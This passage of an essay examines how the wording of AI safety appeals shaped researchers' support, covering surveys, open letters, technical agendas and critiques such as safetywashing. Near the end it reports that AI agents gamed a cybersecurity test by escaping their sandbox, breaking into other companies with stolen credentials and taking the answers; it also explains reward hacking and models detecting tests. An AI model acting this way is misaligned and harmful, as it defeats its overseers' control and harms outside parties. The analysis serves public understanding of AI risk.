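The participants had chosen to follow a blogger who took AI risk seriously, and only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate. A commenter suggested that some had raised their ratings out of politeness, since it was obvious which essays were meant to persuade. More than a third didn't return for the second round. All four essays told readers that they should worry, and none presented the same problems as ordinary computer science, which is the framing that matters most for 2015. Alexander also measured concern, which is closer to believing in the risk than to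 endorsing research on it.

Field's survey included a similar test with experts. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned short texts: Russell's 2014 essay, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing, but opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts.

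Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Their answers to the statement that the risks are overstated varied by about 1.2 points from person to person on a five-point scale. With groups this small, comparing two groups' final answers would usually fail to detect a difference of less than a whole point, so an effect like Alexander's could easily have gone unnoticed.

A blunt message can win over some audiences. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

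The study measured belief and priority separately, which is unusual, but support was already so high that it could hardly rise. There was no comparison group, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to establish anything, but the result is not encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade AI professors.

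### Why these results can't settle 2015

Wording clearly changes researchers' answers to questionnaires, sometimes by decades or several orders of magnitude. These studies don't show whether it influenced Dietterich or Mitchell in January 2015, because none tested either of them, and Grace's series began a year after the letter. Her figure of 49 per cent for 2016 already includes any effect the letter had. Earlier polls of AI experts, in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, put different questions to different groups, so comparing the results can't show how opinion changed.

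The surveys also leave out any harm to a signatory's reputation, because respondents answer in private. If the milder wording worked mainly by making support less embarrassing, a confidential questionnaire would miss most of its effect.

### The experiment nobody ran

A decisive study would have started in 2014 with several hundred AI researchers who had not yet seen the letter. They would first have estimated when human-level AI might arrive and how likely people were to lose control of it. A few weeks later, each would have received one of two appeals at random.

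The first appeal would open with the danger of superintelligence, as Soares and Fallenstein's agenda does. The second would open with dependable software and present the shutdown problem as a question about control. Everything else would be identical, including the length, the names at the top, the list of projects and the amount requested. Otherwise the experiment would have the same flaw as the comparison by Gates and Burns. A third group would read something unrelated, which would show whether the technical version attracts people or the alarming one repels them.

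Afterwards the researchers would estimate the danger again and, as a separate question, say whether they would sign a public call for the research. The organisers would have to publish the names of those who agreed, so that agreeing had a real downside.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The technical appeal wins more signatures, and risk estimates stay the same | Framing changed support without changing risk belief |
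| The technical appeal wins more signatures and raises risk estimates | Seeing the problems spelled out persuaded people of the danger |
| Both appeals win equally many signatures | The choice between these wordings mattered little |

To test the effect of new evidence at the same time, half of each group would also read a summary of the recent results in image recognition, speech and Atari games. If those results were what changed minds, the people who read about them should sign more often, whichever appeal they received, and should give higher estimates of the danger or earlier dates for human-level AI.

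If half the researchers would sign the alarming appeal and 65 per cent would sign the technical one, the study would have needed about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows got 80 replies in total.

Repeating the experiment now would measure something different, because most AI researchers have encountered both versions of the argument many times. First-year students would be less familiar with them, but they have little professional reputation to lose, and the fear of losing it is part of what the experiment would need to measure.

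## Technical agendas and open warnings after 2015

The years after 2015 offer a rough test of the framing explanation. Some advocates went on publishing technical problems, while others began to warn openly of catastrophe. If researchers had accepted the subject only because of its technical wording, the open warnings should have driven many of them away. They didn't, but AI had become far more capable by then, which may be enough to explain why researchers stayed.

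### A robot, a box and a vase

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) took the technical approach further than Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They noted that public discussion of accidents had mostly been about superintelligence. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to produce imprecise speculation.

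"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should not damage things while it works, cheat to raise its score, or go wrong because people can't check its work often. It should also experiment safely while it learns, and notice when a situation is unlike anything in its training.

The first problem is side effects. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for every metre it travels. The direct route is 4 metres long, but a vase stands in the way, and the route around it is 7 metres. The robot would finish with 6 points if it knocked over the vase and 3 if it went around, so it breaks the vase. The designers could deduct points for broken vases, but they would have to do the same for scratched walls, shorted sockets and everything else a robot might damage.

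A more general remedy is to penalise change itself, for example by taking 5 points from the robot for every object, apart from the box, that is no longer as it was at the start. The direct route now scores 1 and the longer route still scores 3, so the vase survives. But if someone puts a coffee cup on a desk, that also counts as a change, and the robot can avoid the penalty by taking the cup away. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The cup would have been there anyway, so the robot loses no points for it. This only works if standing still is harmless, which may not be true of a robot that is carrying something heavy.

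Designers could also penalise a robot's influence over its surroundings, so that it doesn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, captures how precisely an agent can control what happens. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds very little empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A robot penalised for influence might also smash a vase immediately to remove the option of smashing it later.

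A student could test these ideas on a simulated robot that pushes a block past vases, with a new layout each time so that the robot can't memorise the route. The long-term half of the priorities document offered few experiments of this kind. Yet the problem is much the same as in Soares and Fallenstein's story of a superintelligence that covers the natural world with laboratories to cure cancer. In both cases, the designers score only one outcome, so the machine isn't penalised for damaging anything else.

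Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the connection. They cited Bostrom's book, listed his institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community", and expected their work to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by the point in the technical design process at which something went wrong, so it has no obvious place for, say, a manager who ignores complaints about a system already in use. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each that the scheme does not adequately address.

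### Loss of control gets its own heading

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark were on the planning committee. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIRI and several Chinese universities and laboratories.

Much of the document is similar to the 2015 priorities document. The contributors again distinguish building the system right from building the right system, and they quote the same 1994 prediction by Weld and Etzioni that people would reject unsafe agents. They also appeal to readers who care mainly about AI's benefits, writing that trust in AI would give "maximal space for innovation" and avoid a backlash. Rival companies and countries could share some safety research with little downside, much as Boeing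 and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

However, the wording is plainer than in 2015. A separate subsection defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The contributors report that some experts consider this implausible and others likely, and they quote the 2023 statement on extinction in full. They treat the disagreement as a reason to study how to measure the risk, which is close to what some members of the 2009 panel had asked for.

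By the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control had become one of seven policy areas, along with child safety, mental health and cyberattacks. The report followed a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries. It calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. A new fourth part covers how society can withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

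A list of research problems can't give developers incentives to use the methods that result. The contributors describe the 2026 edition as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but they also say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't help enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

Taking part in these meetings also differs from signing a letter. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments, so a contributor need not agree with every heading.

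### Extinction, prohibition and pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement. One was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance". The statement contained no technical detail, but it also did not call for a pause.

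The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, as did Hinton, Bengio and at least six members of the 2009 panel. The Center for AI Safety said people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted signatories to see how many others shared the concern. In terms of the inequality for research endorsement, it hoped to lower *c*, the downside of speaking up, without softening the language.

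On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. O'Brien (2025) described it as aimed at large companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026) quotes Russell as saying that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

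The total eventually reached 71,390 signatories, 5,000 of them from another group's petition. Futurism's *Steves Unite* named Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among the notable absences. All three had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

One objection shows how hard it is to predict what wording will put people off. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange with the policy analyst Dean Ball, who feared that enforcing a prohibition would require a global body with unchecked power. The conditions for lifting the prohibition looked like a concession to people with such worries, but Ball said they bothered him most, since he couldn't see how research could continue in the meantime. He said he would have kept quiet about a flat statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence,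 but Mowshowitz, who had signed the actual statement, didn't believe him.

Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, did sign the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Journalists again overstated the request, as in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

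The letter came out with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 a few days later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who don't do research, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter before it came out and declined to sign.

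### The word or the request?

Side by side, the documents suggest that what a text requests matters more to signatories than how alarming it sounds.

| Document | Danger named | Request | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents | Research and experiments | Six researchers |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control, among others | Stop training stronger models for six months | Musk and many others, but not Altman |
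| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Treat it as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Misuse, malfunction, loss of control | Research, partly shared among rivals | More than 100 participants each time |
| Call for prohibition, October 2025 | Many, including extinction | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, but not Altman or Amodei |
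| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI beyond people's understanding or control | Tools for a later slowdown | Over 1,300 company employees, including Amodei |

The two texts from 2023 are the most useful to compare because AI barely changed between March and May, so new capabilities can't explain why Altman signed the second but not the first. The second text named the worst possible outcome, yet people who had avoided the first still signed it. Amodei's choices follow the same pattern over a longer period, since he signed in 2023 and 2026 but not in 2025.

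This comparison is far from an experiment, since different organisations wrote the two texts and one was much longer. People who run AI companies also have a commercial reason to refuse a pause, however politely someone asks, while a professor without a product to sell might care more about the wording. But the comparison does make it harder to credit the 2015 letter's success to its language. That letter combined mild wording with a request that was easy to agree to, and a sceptic who signed it may have cared only about the request.

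### Why the open warnings can't settle 2015

The researcher described earlier put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and signed because the technical wording lowered his threshold for signing from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent. If by 2023 he has used ChatGPT for six months and puts the risk at 2 per cent, he will sign either a technical appeal or a blunt one. Anyone who met him only in 2023 would wrongly conclude that wording had made no difference to him in 2015.

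The effects of events and wording can mask each other. If AI's progress raises support by 40 percentage points and blunt language lowers it by 15, support still rises by 25. The success of the open warnings therefore shows that researchers don't always need technical language to accept the subject, but they may still have needed it in 2015, when the best-known results were in image recognition and Atari games.

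The 2026 letter is the hardest to interpret because it came a week after an alarming event. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the company Hugging Face and take the test's answers. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally".

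Amodei and colleagues had discussed this kind of behaviour ten years earlier under the name "reward hacking", and Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner also illustrates it. In 2015 the evidence about *q*, the chance that people lose control of very capable AI, had been mostly theoretical. The breach was direct evidence that a system could get out of its developers' control, at least for a while, and it would probably have worried researchers whatever the wording of any letter.

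The technical papers may also have made the later warnings easier to issue. By 2023, seven years of conference sessions, grants and experiments had made AI safety an ordinary research subject, and a professor who mentioned extinction could point to published work on how it might happen. If so, the technical approach helped make the open one popular, though the signatures alone can't show how much.

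### Safetywashing

Technical framing attracts sceptics by offering problems whose solutions would be useful whether or not they are right about AI risk. But companies may solve these problems anyway in the course of building better products, in which case labelling the work "safety" adds only a good reputation.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this happens in *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off a general improvement in AI as progress on safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, so the criticism came from people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

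They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, so one number per model captured most of the differences in scores. Finally, they ranked the models by this number and by their results on a safety test, and checked how closely the two rankings agreed.

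The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models that come first to fifth in ability come second, first, third, fifth and fourth in safety. Four models are one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. A safety test that agrees this closely with ability tells a buyer little that the ability tests didn't.

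Ren and colleagues found correlations of about this size for tests of "alignment", by which they meant how well a model does what people want:

| Test | How it works | Correlation with ability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People compare two anonymous models' answers and vote | 62.1% | 61.5% |

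Tests of AI ability correlate with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, compared with 81.5 per cent for the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams. MT-Bench's correlation with general ability is above the average for AI tests, while Chatbot Arena's is slightly below it. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe both alignment tests as highly correlated, even by the standards of ability tests. They count only correlations under 40 per cent as low.

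A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its alignment score rise and announce that it had made AI safer. Ren and colleagues found that many other safety tests also correlated highly with general ability, and they had trouble predicting which ones would not. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report this correlation.

One possible reply is that the two tests in the table mostly measure whether people like a chatbot's answers. Few people who worry about a machine that resists shutdown would expect such tests to detect one. Ren and colleagues partly agree, since they say that if dangerous exceptions persist in more capable models, current alignment tests fail to capture them. But companies presented work on alignment as safety research, so it was fair to criticize the tests.

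The correlation may also have more than one cause. The companies that can afford the most computing power can probably also afford the most safety training, so their models would rank highest in both ability and safety even if ability did not improve safety. And if a safety problem disappears as AI improves, users benefit whether or not safety researchers deserve the credit.

Defenders of alignment research also reply that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. If so, even a close correlation on today's tests is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave, and the research remains necessary. Ren and colleagues describe this argument but find it too intuitive to rely on. Their study of 26 models could neither confirm nor refute it, because it is a claim about future systems.

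The findings count most against the idea that work on respectable near-term problems will automatically help with long-term ones. Soares and Fallenstein had tried to exclude problems that others would solve anyway, but the later, more popular agendas dropped that criterion or applied it loosely.

### Did the technical wording conceal anything?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that used a cleaning robot as its example, had six authors. At least four of them, Amodei, Olah, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, signed the extinction statement in 2023. The first three also signed "Pacing the Frontier". A suspicious reader could conclude that they had feared for humanity all along and had written about vases and coffee cups to make their fears acceptable to sceptical colleagues.

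The signatures are poor evidence for this because they date from 2023, and the four may have changed their views during the years of rapid progress before then. The paper is better evidence, and it counts against the claim. It mentions the fear of superintelligence on its second page and explains why it leaves the subject out. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had discussed superintelligence at length in the second half of their document. Only someone who read the 2015 letter without properly reading either paper could have missed the connection.

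The usual answer to the charge is that the problems are worth solving whatever one believes about extinction, since a robot that breaks vases is a bad product either way.

This is a good reason to do the research but a weaker reason to keep quiet about motives, because motives affect which problems people work on first. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would make today's robots a little more careful, and the second would matter only for machines much more capable than people. A sceptic who thinks both are about careful robots will choose the first, and a person who fears extinction may choose the second. Both might consider either project worthwhile, but if the funder kept choosing the second, the sceptic would reasonably want to know why.

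The charge of concealment fits the 2026 letter better. Nate Soares, an ally who was glad the letter existed, went through it clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks", because he suspected that the public would take it to mean today's security failures, while the signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He also objected to "security measures", because the phrase suggests that ordinary precautions could contain a self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

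Mowshowitz admitted that the letter's wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended it. He thought people with different levels of fear had good reason to support the same preparations, so the letter didn't need to commit them to one level. He also thought it went about as far as it could without losing important signatories. He would have liked to include Soares's proposed sentence about having the option to stop before automated research runs out of control, but he expected that the word "stop" would have kept too many people from signing.

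They disagree about the audience. Signatories know what they meant by "emerging risks", so the ambiguity doesn't deceive them, but a senator who has only the letter's wording might take it to mean ordinary computer security and respond with measures such as better passwords.

### Yampolskiy and the case against compromise

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has written about AI safety since before the 2015 letter, and he rejects the premise of most technical agendas. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that people probably never will. He compares the search for a permanently safe superintelligence to the search for a perpetual motion machine, because the system would have to stay safe through every future update and attack, and a single failure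 could leave no chance to try again. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity above 99 per cent.

On this view, *r*, the fraction of the risk that research could remove, is close to zero. Ng thought much the same in 2015, but because he found the danger too remote to work on, whereas Yampolskiy finds it too hard to solve. Yampolskiy thinks the only remedy is not to build superintelligence. He also considers mild wording harmful, because a list of research problems implies that they have solutions and so encourages companies to carry on while somebody looks for them.

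Yampolskiy's argument is stronger against guarantees of safety than against research in general. People cross bridges that nobody has proved safe in every possible earthquake, because engineers have made collapse unlikely enough. Impossibility results of the kind he relies on usually rule out a method that works in every case, but leave open whether some method works well enough in the cases that arise. He would reply that a collapsing bridge kills some of the people on it, while a failure of control could kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. That justifies a much higher standard of safety, but it doesn't show that the standard can't be met.

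It is also hard to persuade an audience that doom is nearly certain. The 2025 call for prohibition avoided this problem by requiring only that companies wait for a scientific consensus. Both Yampolskiy, who would expect to wait forever, and an optimist who would expect to wait ten years could sign it.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) recommend nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's approach. They think too many people now equate AI safety with preventing extinction. In their view, this may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

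Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research to show how broad the field is. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*, the 2015 priorities document and one by Yampolskiy. They started with nearly 2,800 papers and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training images that make a program less accurate. Others dealt with hostile inputs, opaque systems and robots that take dangerous actions while they learn. Only some discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues existing safety engineering for aircraft and medicines.

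Their method made this result likely. They searched for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word for programs that cope with noisy data. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and ended their search in November 2023. They acknowledge the last two limits. The review shows that much safety research does not need superintelligence as a motive, but it can't establish how much attention extinction deserves, because the number of papers on a danger is a poor measure of its size.

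Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcome the breadth that Bostrom feared in 2015. If a paper on mislabelled photographs counts as AI safety, a government can double its spending on AI safety without paying for any research on loss of control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh hope that a broader field will attract more money and that newcomers will bring fresh perspectives to existential risk too. They say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk, and Kasirzadeh had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

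Their third drawback is a prediction that talk of extinction makes sceptics resist safety measures, but counting papers doesn't test it. The 2026 Singapore document is slight evidence against it. Its contributors plainly discussed loss of control alongside sexual-abuse images and faulty software agents, and companies and government institutes from 13 countries still took part. However, people who found the subject ridiculous would probably not have come to Singapore.
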